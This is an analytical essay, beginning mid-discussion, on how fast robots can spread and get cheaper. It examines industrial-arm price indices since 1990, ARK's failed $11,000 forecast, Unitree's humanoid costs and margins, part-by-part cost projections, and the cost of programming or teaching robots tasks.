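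Lee cannot say exactly why the robots did not spread faster, but he doubts that the hardware needed a breakthrough. He suspects that making the robots reliable and easy to repair took years, that people still had to maintain them, and that the margins on delivering lunch were too thin to pay for faster growth. A humanoid has many more joints to repair, but it could also do better-paid work than carrying lunch, so the comparison does not entirely support Lee's view.

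Whether growth is slow also depends on what it is compared with. Starship's fleet grew by about 52% a year between 2018 and 2025, well above the 30% that Todd treats as a lower bound for robots. Brooks calls the 38% yearly growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket very high for any complex technology, and admits he did not foresee it. But a technology that grows fast from a small base can stay rare for a long time. At 52% a year, Starship would have about 5,600 robots at the end of 2027, less than half the 12,000 it hopes for, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Lieferroboter trotzen Schnee, Eis und dem Fachkräftemangel*.

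Self-driving cars took longer still. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich. He first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's robotaxis in 2012, and in August 2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 cars in San Francisco. When a reader suggested that development cycles were getting shorter, Brooks answered that people always believe their own time is different. His answer is a fair warning about hype, but it does not address the evidence that growth has sped up, such as the recent jump in humanoid shipments.

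### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee's remaining objection would apply even to robots with perfect bodies. He imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from developing a particular fault.

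Cotra answers that companies can train AI on this knowledge while the workers are still there, and have good reason to, because the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects for AI chips. She adds that a capable enough AI could also learn as a newcomer does, by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error. Lee agrees that more chip factories would be very profitable, but he suspects that existing factories have already automated most routine work and that the scarce workers are those who know what to do when a machine breaks. Learning that by trial and error could be slow, since each failed attempt may use up costly materials and machine time.

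Collier raised a harder case with Cotra, the many suppliers further up the chain, where recording what workers know is less profitable. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill such gaps. Lee replies that the remaining tasks are scattered across the world, in mines and crawl spaces and up telephone poles, and someone has to be there to do them. He doubts that a few thousand people could cover them all.

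However, he thinks AI could direct human workers through cameras and earpieces, and run a whole society that way, a decade or more before robots could replace those workers. This is in some tension with his point about chip factories, because an AI directing people there would already need much of the unwritten knowledge. If it had that knowledge, the remaining obstacles to replacing the workers would be robots' hands, repairs and cost.

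### Questions of fact that divide the two views

Prices, factory records and tests can settle much of this disagreement, or at least narrow it.

1. Have industrial arms, which factories have bought for decades, become cheaper at anything like the pace of computers?
2. Did humanoids get cheaper because makers learned to build the same machine for less, or because they switched to smaller models and cheaper parts? Savings of the second sort may run out sooner.
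3. What does it cost to teach a robot a new task, and does each task make the next one cheaper? Brooks's argument implies that tasks that depend on touch will stay expensive.
4. In factories where robots already make robots, which jobs do people still do, and is their share shrinking towards zero or settling at Lee's last few per cent?
5. Can robots put together parts as precise as the ones inside their own joints?
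6. Can robots diagnose and repair other robots, or will a growing fleet need a growing number of technicians?
7. How much of the supply chain, from mines to chip factories, could robots run by themselves, and how quickly could their numbers double if they did?

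## How industrial robot prices have moved since 1990

Factories have bought industrial arms in volume for decades, so the arms' price record is the best available test of whether robots get cheaper as computers did. The longest price series come from the International Federation of Robotics and the Bank of Japan. The federation, a trade association, gathers sales figures from robot makers and national industry groups. Since 1990, the bank has included robots in its index of the prices companies charge one another.

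### Average prices by country

*Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2021) collects the federation's average selling prices from its annual reports. Each price is the value of a country's robot market in one year divided by the number of robots delivered that year. The table gives some of these prices in thousands of dollars.

| | 1993 | 2001 | 2007 | 2013 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
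| North America | 107 | 82 | 66 | 61 | 53 |
| Germany | 90 | 47 | 64 | 76 | 50 |
| South Korea | 39 | 23 | 33 | 24 | 22 |
| China | – | – | 51 | 51 | 32 |

In the North American series, the average robot price was $112,000 in 1990 and fell by a little over half in the next 29 years, or about 2.6% a year. US consumer prices roughly doubled over the same period, so the fall after inflation was about three-quarters, or nearly 5% a year.

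Prices in other countries moved much less steadily. A robot in Germany cost less in 2001 than in 2019. In Italy the average price rose from $66,000 in 2001 to $173,000 in 2008, an increase that production costs alone cannot explain. The federation converts local currencies into dollars, so a weak dollar raises the European figures. The averages also count small and heavy robots equally, and the federation believes that a shift towards smaller robots explains part of the recent decline.

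The averages cover only the robot, which the federation puts at roughly a third of the cost of a complete system with software and surrounding equipment. The Chinese figures are the federation's own estimates, and the French, Italian and British series stop before 2019.

### The federation's quality-adjusted index

Between 1990 and 2005 the federation also compiled price indices that avoid distortion from changes in the mix of robots. Five multinational robot makers reported the list prices and specifications of two clearly defined models each year. One index follows those prices. The other estimates what a robot with 2005 specifications would have cost in each earlier year.

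To make that estimate, the federation split a robot into a controller, weighted at 20%, and mechanical parts. It assumed that controllers got cheaper at the same rate as computers in US price statistics. It gave half of the mechanical weight to parts that do not change, such as casings. For the rest, it tracked payload, repeatability, speed and reach, and assumed that a robot's cost rises in proportion to improvements in them.

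With exchange rates held at their 1990 level, the robot price index, unadjusted for quality, fell by 47% between 1990 and 2005, or about 4% a year. The quality-adjusted index fell by 78%, or nearly 10% a year, so a robot of 2005 quality would have cost about 4.5 times as much in 1990. Exchange rates matter a good deal because about 90% of robot makers were European or Japanese. Between 2001 and 2004, the unadjusted index rose by 36% for American buyers at current exchange rates, while the fixed-rate index fell by 5%.

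Almost all of the fall in the quality-adjusted index came by 1999. The index dropped by about 13% a year from 1990 to 1999, then by about 4% a year until 2005. The federation joined the results of one survey that ran up to 1999 and another that began in 2001, so the change of survey may account for part of the slowdown. The method also assumes that controller prices follow computer prices, so the robot index includes some of the progress in computing. The federation stopped compiling the indices after 2005 because of the effort involved and its rules on protecting members' data.

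### Robot quality in Japan, 1990 to 2018

Fujiwara, Kimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Robot Quality*, extended the price record to 2018 and estimated how fast robots were improving. They calculated unadjusted average prices from Japan Robot Association (JARA) data by dividing sales by the number of units for each combination of industry and application, such as arc welding in car factories. There are up to 884 combinations a year, but about two-thirds are empty, which left 8,266 prices over the whole period.

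The Bank of Japan's robot index already corrects for quality. Fujiwara and colleagues therefore obtained quality by division:

quality = unadjusted price index ÷ quality-adjusted price index

If buyers pay the same average price as last year, but the price of a robot of fixed quality has fallen by 10%, the average robot must be about 11% better (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11).

The unadjusted index is hard to calculate because most robots in the data have similar prices but a few are extremely expensive. It is not obvious how much those few should count, so Fujiwara and colleagues tried three approaches.

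The index-number approach uses the same kinds of averages and medians as ordinary price statistics. Some versions weight each category by its sales. Others use only the middle tenth of price changes, so that a few expensive machines cannot determine the result.

The stochastic approach treats each category's price change as a common trend plus noise:

Δp = g + η + ε

Here Δp is the yearly change in the logarithm of a category's price, g is the change shared by all categories that year, η is a constant particular to the category, and ε is random. A regression estimates g for each year. Because the regression uses price changes within categories, a shift in sales from expensive categories to cheap ones does not affect the estimates.

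The structural approach assumes that buyers minimise their costs and that a category's share of all robot spending depends only on its price relative to an overall price level P. Fujiwara and colleagues estimated the shape of that relationship from the data, then found the value of P for each year that made all the shares add up to one. This index does include the effects of a changing mix and of very expensive robots.

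| Approach | Yearly change in quality, 2000–2009 | Yearly change in quality, 2010–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Index-number (eight versions) | +0.1% to +1.9% | −4.1% to −0.8% |
| Stochastic (two versions) | about +1.5% | −5.6% to −3.8% |
| Structural (two versions) | +0.8% to +1.2% | +0.3% to +1.0% |

Fujiwara and colleagues conclude that quality grew about three percentage points a year more slowly in the 2010s than in the 2000s. They report an average slowdown of 3.3 points for the six measures least sensitive to outliers and mix, but four of the six differences in their table repeat the growth rate for the 2010s. Calculated from the growth rates they list, the average is 4.1 points. The slowdown averages 2.2 points for the other six measures and about three points for all twelve. The structural approach supports their conclusion much less strongly, since one of its two versions shows a slight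 acceleration.

A negative figure evidently reflects buyers choosing cheaper, less capable robots, not makers building worse ones. The Bank of Japan's index, which tracks the price of a robot of fixed quality, fell quickly in the 1990s, more slowly in the 2000s and hardly at all in the eight years after 2010. The average price that buyers paid kept falling in the 2010s, and in most versions of the unadjusted index it fell faster than before.

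The same division applied to the federation's two indices gives quality growth of nearly 9% a year from 1990 to 1999 and about 2% a year from 1999 to 2005. As in the Japanese data, the fast improvement is in the past, but in these figures most of the slowdown comes around 2000 instead of 2010.

The weakest part of this evidence is the Bank of Japan's correction for quality, because the bank does not publish how it adjusts robots in particular. According to 2008 figures for the wider group of machinery that includes robots, it adjusted 48% of items by asking makers what an improvement had cost to produce, and 38% by treating the new model as equivalent to the old one. Both methods can miss an improvement that costs nothing extra to build, such as better control software. If they do, the bank's index has fallen too little and Fujiwara and colleagues' estimate of quality growth is too low. They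 acknowledge that their study leaves out software advances that widen what robots can do. It also covers only Japanese makers, so it misses the rise of Chinese ones.

### Prices in the 2020s

The average robot price rose by about 7% in 2022, according to the market research firm Interact Analysis, cited in Drives & Controls' *More than 500,000 robots shipped in 2023 as prices fell*. The firm attributed the rise to the pandemic, energy costs and inflation. It had expected prices to fall in 2023, but they stayed close to their 2022 level, partly because buyers were choosing robots for heavier loads. It then forecast a decline of about 3% a year from 2024 to 2028, which would leave prices about 14% below their 2023 level.

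American and Japanese prices rose in 2025. RoboticsTomorrow's *Robot Orders Grow 6.6% in 2025 as General Industries Drive Broader Automation* (2026) reports that North American companies ordered 36,766 robots for $2.25 billion, or about $61,200 each. The number of robots rose by 6.6% and their value by 10.1%, so the average price rose by about 3%. The 2025 average was 16% above the federation's figure for 2019, although US consumer prices rose by about a quarter in the same period.

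In Japan, JARA's *Orders, Production and Shipments of Manipulators and Robots by Applications* puts production in 2025 at 207,004 units worth ¥945 billion, or about ¥4.57 million each, 3% more than in 2024. The Bank of Japan's producer price index, which covers goods of all kinds, rose 2.3% in the year to January 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Producer Prices Rise 2.3 Pct in Jan* (2026), so robot prices rose roughly in line with those of other goods. Particular models may still have fallen in price if buyers moved to larger ones, which would raise these averages.

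The world average is much lower than the American one. *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (International Federation of Robotics [IFR], 2026) put the yearly value of the world market at $16.7 billion, apparently for 2024. Factories installed 542,076 robots that year (IFR, 2025), which makes about $30,800 each. The IFR calculates average prices for only five countries (China, the United States, Japan, Germany and South Korea) and estimates the world's total market value from them.

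China pulls that average down. It took 59% of all new robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, and Chinese makers supplied 55% of them. In 2019, the last year for which Jurkat and colleagues give both prices, a robot in China cost about 40% less than one in North America. As China's share of sales grows, the world average can fall even if no robot becomes cheaper.

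### The forecast of an $11,000 robot

Korus (2017) applied Wright's law to industrial robots for the investment firm ARK Invest in *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand*, which ARK updated in January 2019. He estimated a learning rate of about 50% and forecast that a robot would cost less than $11,000 by 2025. ARK expected the lower price to lift sales from about 380,000 robots in 2017 to 3.4 million in 2025. According to Korus, Boston Consulting Group expected a price of about $24,000 because it thought material costs would stop the long decline in prices. Korus replied that makers would find new ways to save, such as 3D printing, which he thought could cut material use by up to 75%.

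Factories installed a little over 600,000 robots in 2025, less than a fifth of the number ARK had forecast. Sales grew by about 6% a year, but meeting the forecast would have required growth of more than 30%. The average price in 2024 was nearly three times what ARK had expected for 2025, and a further fall of 3% would have left it near $30,000.

Boston Consulting Group's forecast was much closer. US consumer prices rose by about 28% between 2017 and 2024, so $30,800 in 2024 was worth about $24,000 in 2017 dollars. The forecast was almost exact if the firm meant constant dollars, and about a fifth too low if it meant 2025 dollars.

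ARK's error may come partly from its starting price. Korus predicted a fall of 50% to 60%, which ends at $11,000 only if the starting price is between $22,000 and $27,500. Jurkat and colleagues' 2017 averages are all higher, from $28,760 in China to $78,670 in Germany. ARK may have tracked smaller robots or defined the price differently, so the percentage change is a fairer test than the dollar figure. ARK's forecast was wrong on that measure too. The average North American price rose 6%, from $57,670 in 2017 to about $61,200 in 2025.

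Weak sales do not explain why the price failed to halve. The federation counts five million robots in use and assumes that each lasts 12 years. Including scrapped machines, probably seven or eight million have ever been installed, around four million of them in 2018 or later. Cumulative output has therefore roughly doubled since ARK's forecast, which at a 50% learning rate should have halved the price even without a sales boom.

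The learning rate itself was wrong, apparently because ARK mistook a shift in what buyers chose for a fall in the cost of making robots. Korus noted that robot prices had halved over the previous decade while makers' gross margins stayed stable, and took this as a sign that manufacturing had become more efficient. But margins would also stay stable if makers sold more small, cheap robots at their usual markup. Fujiwara and colleagues' results suggest that much of the price decline came from such a shift, at least in Japan, where the price of fixed capability was flat during most of that decade.

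ARK's sales forecast depended on its price forecast, because ARK derived it from how strongly demand had responded to lower prices. The sales forecast was also vulnerable because the robot is only part of what a buyer pays for. If the robot is a third of the system's cost, a $24,000 robot comes in a $72,000 system. Cutting the robot's price to $11,000 lowers the system's cost to $59,000, which saves the buyer only 18%. Korus did expect installation to get cheaper too, with robots that needed little programming and no safety cages.

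ARK's claims about performance were better supported. Korus noted that since 2015 robots had become eight times better at picking up and placing items. Such gains come largely from software and machine vision, and neither the average prices nor the Japanese quality measure would fully reflect them.

### Robots against computers

The quality-adjusted price of a robot arm fell about 4.5-fold between 1990 and 2005 on the federation's index. Over the same period, the cost of computation fell more than 10,000-fold at the rate Nordhaus measured. The table compares the yearly rates.

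| Series | Years | Yearly change in price |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots, federation's quality-adjusted index | 1990–1999 | −13% |
| Same index | 1999–2005 | −4% |
| Industrial robots in Japan, Bank of Japan's quality-adjusted index | 2010–2018 | about 0 |
| Average robot price, North America | 1990–2019 | −2.6% |
| Average robot price, North America | 2019–2025 | +2.5% |
| Computation on general-purpose processors | 2005–2015 | −19% |
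| Same | 2015–2022 | −3% |
| Computation on AI chips | 2023–2025 | −33% |

The robot prices are not adjusted for inflation. Adjusting them would add two or three percentage points to the annual rate of decline, which would narrow the gap with computing but still leave a large one. In the 1990s, robot arms got cheaper about as fast as lithium-ion batteries have since 1991. After that, they improved roughly as fast as general-purpose processors did in their slowest recent years.

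This record is evidence against forecasts that treat robots like computers, but it is weaker evidence against the 20% learning rate that Todd assumed for humanoids. The average North American price rose by 6% between 2017 and 2025 while US consumer prices rose by about 30%, so the real price fell by nearly a fifth. The world's cumulative output of robots roughly doubled over the same period. One region's average is a crude basis for a learning rate, since the mix of robots may have changed, but this fall fits a 20% rate much better than a 50% rate.

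Even at a 20% learning rate, robot arms would get cheaper slowly. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. If growth continued at about that pace, the next doubling of cumulative output would take eight or nine years, and prices would fall by about 2.5% a year, close to the 3% that Interact Analysis expects.

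## What has made humanoid robots cheaper

The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell 72% in two years, while the average price of an industrial arm rose slightly in North America and Japan. Unitree is one of the few humanoid makers whose production costs are public, because it had to disclose them when it applied to list its shares in Shanghai in 2026. Its accounts indicate that the price fell mostly because Unitree made less profit on each robot, and that the cost of building one fell much less.

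### Unitree's prices and costs

Unitree's prospectus gives the number of humanoids sold each year, the revenue from them and the cost of producing them. Dividing the revenue and the production cost by the number sold gives the average price and cost of one robot, here in yuan.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids sold | 5 | 412 | 5,215 |
| Average selling price | 593,400 | 260,400 | 166,400 |
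| Production cost per robot | 73,200 | 80,100 | 61,300 |
| Gross profit per robot | 520,200 | 180,400 | 105,100 |
| Gross margin (profit as a share of price) | 87.67% | 69.26% | 63.18% |

Between 2023 and 2025 the price fell by 427,000 yuan and the production cost by about 12,000, so cheaper production accounts for less than 3% of the price cut. The production cost rose by 9% in 2024, even though Unitree had started selling a smaller model, then fell by 23% in 2025. That decrease accounts for about a fifth of the 2025 price cut.

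Unitree could charge eight times its production cost in 2023 because almost no other company was selling humanoids. It warns investors that its first five robots, all full-size H1s, are not comparable with later ones. In May 2024 it launched the G1, a medium-sized humanoid with a lower price, cost and margin, which soon became its main seller. As competitors multiplied, Unitree cut prices in 2025 to defend its position.

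Higher sales also let Unitree spread its design costs, which the production cost excludes, over more robots. In 2023 it spent 4.35 million yuan on its two humanoid development projects, or 870,000 yuan for each robot it sold that year, which is more than the robots' price. In 2025 it spent 50.3 million yuan on three such projects, or about 9,600 yuan per robot. These sums exclude research on AI models and shared parts, and include some work on future robots. Design work now amounts to about 6% of the average price, so a further tenfold rise in sales would lower the price by only about 5%.

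At 2025 exchange rates, 61,300 yuan is about $8,500, already below the $10,700 that Todd's calculation reaches after ten more doublings of production. But Todd started from a $100,000 humanoid meant to do a person's work. The nearest Chinese equivalent is probably the full-size humanoid from UBTECH, a Shenzhen robot maker. According to *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至* (张, 2026), UBTECH sold 1,079 of them in 2025 for about 820 million yuan, including related services. That is 760,000 yuan each, or roughly $105,000. The two companies' prices differed more than fourfold that year, so an average "humanoid price" depends heavily on which humanoids it includes.

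### Why these figures do not give a learning rate

Unitree had sold five humanoids by the end of 2023 and 5,632 by the end of 2025. (It shipped more than 5,500 in 2025 alone, but had not booked all of them as sales.) The total therefore grew about 1,130-fold, which is just over ten doublings. If n is the number of doublings, the learning rate is:

1 − (final price ÷ starting price)^(1/n)

A price ratio of 0.28 and an n of 10.1 give a rate of about 12%. Using the production cost ratio of 0.84 instead gives a rate of less than 2%.

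Neither figure is a true learning rate. The fall in price mostly reflects a shrinking profit margin, and both series switch from a large robot to a smaller one, whereas Wright's law assumes a fixed design. Starting the count at only five robots also distorts the result, because more than six of the ten doublings took place between the fifth robot and the 417th, when Unitree was still making humanoids in small batches. If Unitree had sold 50 in 2023 at the same price, the same price fall would give a learning rate of 17%.

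Unitree also had experience building robots before its first humanoid. It sold 3,121 four-legged robots in 2023, and it says the parts they share with its humanoids have kept the humanoids' cost down. Starting the count in 2024 avoids the worst of these problems and gives about 11% by price and 7% by cost, though these figures still combine the H1 and G1.

The four-legged robots are a better test, since Unitree has made them in the thousands throughout this period. Their production cost fell 39%, from 21,500 yuan in 2023 to 13,100 in 2025, while their average price fell 21%, from 38,300 to 30,300 yuan. Unitree learned to build them for less and kept part of the saving, so its gross margin on them rose from 44% to 57%.

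Counting sales from the start of 2023, the cost of a four-legged robot fell about 14% with each doubling of cumulative sales. Unitree had sold some before then, so the real number of doublings is smaller and the fall per doubling should be larger. But sales shifted towards the cheaper consumer model, the Go2, in 2024, which makes the fall look larger than it was. If 14% is roughly right for humanoids too, Todd's $100,000 robot would cost about $23,000 after ten doublings, more than twice his figure.

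### What the parts cost

Materials made up 82% of Unitree's production costs in 2025 and direct labour about 8%, so whether humanoids keep getting cheaper depends mostly on the cost of their parts. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, from April 2026, breaks down the cost of a typical humanoid's parts, which it estimates at $30,000 to $150,000. The table shows this breakdown and one possible split for a robot with $50,000 of parts.

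| Part | McKinsey's share of the total | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% | $25,000 |
| Sensors and cameras | 10–20% | $7,500 |
| Computers and control | 10–15% | $6,000 |
| Frame and structure | 5–10% | $3,500 |
| Battery | 5–10% | $3,000 |
| Wiring, cooling and the rest | 10–15% | $5,000 |

Cheaper chips would do little to lower the cost of a robot with this split. If its computers and control electronics cost 90% less, the parts would cost $44,600, a saving of 11% (9% to 13.5% across McKinsey's whole range). Halving the cost of the actuators would save $12,500, more than twice as much. McKinsey describes a cost of under $20,000 as the industry's usual long-term target, but this robot's actuators alone cost $25,000.

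A humanoid's actuators cost so much partly because it needs so many. Tesla's Optimus has 28 in its body and another 50 in its hands. Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute for manufacturing, modelled the costs of low-cost, mid-range and high-end humanoids and identified flexible hands as the biggest bottleneck. A humanoid with simple grippers avoids much of that expense but gives up much of the dexterity that Brooks thinks humanoids will need.

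Unitree's spending on materials has shifted in the same direction. Mechanical parts, such as machined and die-cast metal, rose from 40% of the total in 2023 to 51% in 2025, while electronic components fell from 32% to 22%. Unitree attributes part of the change to using up electronics it had stockpiled in 2022, and part to new designs that need fewer electronic components.

### Which parts get cheap quickly

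The quickest savings come from parts that other industries buy in bulk, such as the motors and batteries used in drones and electric cars, cameras, and ordinary bearings. Robot makers can buy these at close to their mass-market price after some adaptation and certification. In ECNS's *Prices plummet seen in commercial, industrial sectors as production surges*, Guo Tao, a researcher at a Chinese consultancy, estimates that more than half of a humanoid's core components can come from the supply chains for electric cars.

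Some of the most expensive parts have no such mass market. Strain-wave gears are compact speed reducers in which a thin toothed ring flexes inside a rigid one. Making them requires special tools and precise measuring equipment, and customers test them for a long time before placing large orders. Planetary roller screws use threaded rollers to turn a motor's rotation into a strong push in a straight line. Few companies make them, whereas ordinary ball screws have a large market in machine tools. Strong motors need rare-earth magnets, whose prices depend on mining, refining and Chinese export licences as well as on how many robots a company makes. According to McKinsey, China controls about 90% of magnet processing and refining.

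McKinsey describes a circular problem with such parts. Suppliers will not build high-volume production lines until humanoid makers place large, predictable orders, and the makers cannot sell enough robots to place those orders until the parts are cheaper. 绿的谐波 (2026), the Chinese reducer maker known in English as Leaderdrive, increased its revenue by 47% in 2025, while its gross margin fell only 0.63 percentage points, to 36.91%. It evidently did not yet have to give up much of its margin to increase sales.

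Unitree has partly avoided the problem by designing and making its own joints. Its humanoids use planetary reducers, in which several small gears circle a central one, with teeth shaped to withstand the shocks of walking. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, says making the main parts in-house has lowered both purchasing and manufacturing costs (郑, 2026, *宇树科技IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*). Unitree can spread the expense of making its own parts over the thousands of four-legged robots it sells, an advantage that a start-up making fifty humanoids a year lacks. McKinsey thinks most makers build their own actuators only because no supplier offers suitable ones.

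In 钛媒体's June 2026 article *2026年，人形机器人关键零部件成本降了多少？*, Dong Ye, an executive at Quanzhibo, a Chinese maker of complete robot joints, says his company's costs have fallen 10% to 15% in a year. He also says that battery packs have become about 25% cheaper and that industrial depth cameras cost 70% less than two years ago, thanks to robot vacuum cleaners. According to the article, force sensors that measure pushes and twists in every direction cost 20,000 to 30,000 yuan last year, and leading Chinese makers now sell them for 5,000 to 8,000 yuan.

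The fall in force sensor prices is surprising because McKinsey lists these sensors among the parts most likely to run short. Each one needs careful calibration, and they have few buyers outside robotics. Prices can still collapse, much as Unitree's did, when new makers enter a small market where the existing ones charged a lot. Such a fall may be a poor guide to production costs, and makers can't repeat it once profits are thin.

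The cost saving on joints, by contrast, is real but has a natural limit. Dong says the share of usable core components rose from about 85% to more than 98%. Because the cost of rejected parts is spread over the good ones, this improvement alone would cut the cost of a good part by about 13%. That would account for nearly all of Quanzhibo's saving if it applied to the whole joint. The share of usable parts cannot rise above 100%, so little more can be saved this way.

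At these rates, the parts that get cheaper most slowly come to make up most of the cost in the $50,000 example. The table uses assumed yearly price falls of 50% for sensors as a group, 33% for computing (the rate Epoch AI measured for AI chips) and 10% for the frame (close to what another Chinese robot maker reports for machined parts).

| Part | Yearly fall | Cost after one year | Cost after five years |
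|---|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 12.5% | $21,900 | $12,800 |
| Sensors and cameras | 50% | $3,750 | $230 |
| Computers and control | 33% | $4,000 | $800 |
| Frame and structure | 10% | $3,150 | $2,100 |
| Battery | 25% | $2,250 | $700 |
| Wiring, cooling and the rest | 0% | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | | about $40,000 | about $21,600 |

The total falls by 20% in the first year but only 12% in the fifth, because actuators make up 59% of it by then. These assumptions are generous. A $230 set of sensors is implausible, and robot makers may use any savings on computing to buy more powerful chips, as buyers of AI models have done. Even so, the robot still costs more than the $20,000 target after five years of uninterrupted progress.

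### The price cuts of 2026

The G1 is the cleanest comparison because it is the same model in both years. Its starting price fell 14%, from 99,000 yuan in 2025 to 85,000 by August 2026. Unitree's average humanoid price fell 36% between 2024 and 2025, but the model mix also changed in that time.

Unitree has also introduced a much cheaper line, the R1, which starts at 26,900 yuan, or just under $4,000. That is less than half of what an average Unitree humanoid cost to make in 2025, so the R1 must be much simpler unless Unitree is selling it at a loss. Noetix, another Chinese maker, lists its small Bumi humanoid at 9,998 yuan. During an online shopping festival in June, a subsidy brought one humanoid with that list price below 9,500 yuan, less than the price of a new iPhone. Dong says makers reach such prices by leaving out precise sensors and using fewer joints, and he sees the low prices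 more as a sales strategy than a technical advance.

Larger robots are getting cheaper too, but they still cost far more than smaller ones. According to ECNS, the average price of Leju Robotics' Kuavo humanoid fell nearly 26% in 2025, to 308,100 yuan, and Astribot's industrial T1 starts at 89,900 yuan. Dong says an industrial humanoid usually costs 500,000 to 700,000 yuan, down from around a million last year. He Jingjie, marketing director of a company that makes wheeled bases for humanoids, disagrees that prices have fallen widely. He told 钛媒体 that most designs are still immature and that cutting costs too early could slow their development.

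He estimates that a wheeled humanoid able to do useful work costs about 150,000 yuan to build, including 50,000 for the base, 60,000 for the arms and 20,000 for the hands. He thinks the cost of the base and of the arms would each have to fall to 30,000 yuan, and that of the hands to 10,000, before such a robot could sell for less than 100,000. He also says makers must first find out which jobs customers want the robots to do.

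Unitree's average price may soon fall sharply again without any robot getting cheaper, because its models vary so widely in price. If half its customers bought R1s at 30,000 yuan and the other half paid last year's average of 166,400 yuan, the new average would be 98,200 yuan, 41% lower.

Competition could reduce prices further even if production costs stay the same. Four comparable Chinese companies, including UBTECH and Leju, had an average gross margin of about 44% in 2025, although they also sell other products. At that margin, a robot that costs 61,300 yuan to make would sell for about 110,000 yuan, a third less than Unitree charged. Unitree warns that cooling demand from firms that rent out robots could lead to price competition. Its revenue growth slowed to 68% in the first quarter of 2026, and its profit before one-off items fell by 53% as spending on research and marketing rose.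 Competition can lower prices only until margins run out, unless production costs also fall.

### Estimates from outside the accounts

Righetti's comparison of his old $1 million humanoid with a $50,000 equivalent avoids the problem of changing size, so it is good evidence that a given kind of humanoid has become cheaper to buy. But the older robot was a laboratory machine built when few people bought humanoids, so its price probably included a large share of its design costs. A maker can get the saving from spreading those costs over thousands of robots instead of a handful only once, so the comparison is a poor guide to how prices will change over the next twenty years.

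Goldman Sachs reported in early 2024 that the cost of making a humanoid had fallen by 40% in about a year, from between $50,000 and $250,000 to between $30,000 and $150,000. Its analysts had expected a fall of 15% to 20%. Two years later, McKinsey gave the same range of $30,000 to $150,000. Either costs for the typical humanoid have barely moved since Goldman's report, or McKinsey's estimate relies on Goldman's, so the 40% fall is weak evidence of a continuing trend. Unitree's $8,500 is far below both ranges, which evidently cover larger or more capable robots.

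Zhao Tongyang, the head of the Shenzhen humanoid maker EngineAI, reports a much steeper fall. According to TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026), he put the cost of a humanoid able to do practical work at under 100,000 yuan in August 2026, compared with more than a million three years earlier. That would be an average fall of more than half each year. His figure is well below He Jingjie's 150,000 yuan from two months before, and he did not say whether he meant the production cost or the price to the buyer. If the million was a price from when sellers could charge what they liked, much of the fall was probably in their profit.

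*Humanoid Robots' Production Costs to Drop 70% Over Next Decade, Report Says* (Qian, 2025) describes a more modest forecast by the consultancy Bain, which expects a humanoid's bill of materials to fall 60% to 70% by 2035, from $40,000–50,000 to $10,000–20,000, or about 10% a year. Bain bases this partly on electric cars, whose bill of materials fell 50% to 60% in the past decade. It attributes about 40% of a humanoid's production cost to roller screws and force sensors, which it expects to become 70% to 80% cheaper. That would account for about half of the total saving, and everything else would still have to get cheaper by half or more.

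If the force sensor prices that Dong describes are typical, that part of Bain's forecast has nearly come true within a year. Roller screws could also become cheaper if many car-parts makers enter the market. The Chinese supplier Shuanglin has already entered it, because it had learned to cut threads and gears by making car-seat motors.

Bain also expects makers to sell six million humanoids a year by 2035. Steady growth to that level would take cumulative production from roughly 20,000 at the end of 2025 to about 14 million, or between nine and ten doublings. The forecast cost reduction then implies a learning rate of around 10%, which is half the rate Todd assumes and somewhat lower than the 14% from Unitree's four-legged robots.

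Buyers pay more than the cost of the parts. If Bain's robot contained $15,000 of parts in 2035, materials made up 82% of its production cost, as at Unitree, and the maker had a 44% gross margin, it would sell for about $33,000. Spread over RethinkX's five years of nearly constant use, that price comes to 82 cents an hour. Over three years of one shift a day, it comes to $5.50 an hour. Neither figure includes installation, repairs or teaching the robot its job.

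## What it costs to teach a robot a task

A factory that buys an industrial arm usually spends more on making it useful than on the arm itself. The International Federation of Robotics estimates that the arm is about a third of the cost of a complete system. At that ratio, the average North American buyer in 2025 would have spent about $122,000 on the rest of the system. Companies whose robots learn from examples hope to avoid much of that spending.

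### Programming a robot for one job

In the older method, an engineer programs a series of positions and the arm repeats them. In an essay co-written with a robot maker's chief executive, McCormick calls this motion replay and puts it at the simple end of a range that extends to robots that can follow an instruction like "clean this up". Replay works as long as every part arrives in the same place. Bent boxes, changing light and worn fixtures can all make it fail, so engineers add clamps, guides, cameras and fences to keep the job constant.

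The $122,000 covers that equipment as well as the engineers' time, so programming is only part of the cost. Better learning could still reduce both expenses, because a robot that can cope with a misplaced part needs fewer clamps and guides.

Programming is a one-off cost, so it matters most for short production runs. If a firm pays engineers $40,000 to set up an arm that then does the same job for five years at 2,000 hours a year, the setup adds $4 to the cost of each hour. If the product changes every year and the engineers have to start again, the setup adds $20 an hour.

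*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, describes two views of what more adaptable robots would be worth to manufacturers. One is that specialised machines already do most of the repetitive manual work in factories, so extra dexterity would add little. The other is that cheaper teaching would let smaller firms automate even if they cannot justify a custom line. The difference between $4 and $20 an hour supports the second view, at least for firms that often change what they make.

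### From a demonstration to a trained robot

The newer method starts with an operator doing the task by teleoperation. A computer records the robot's state and camera views throughout, as Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* explains. In training, a model receives the record of one moment and predicts the robot's next movement, for example as a set of joint angles. The training software then adjusts the model to reduce the difference between its prediction and what the operator did. A one-minute recording sampled ten times a second would supply about 600 training examples.

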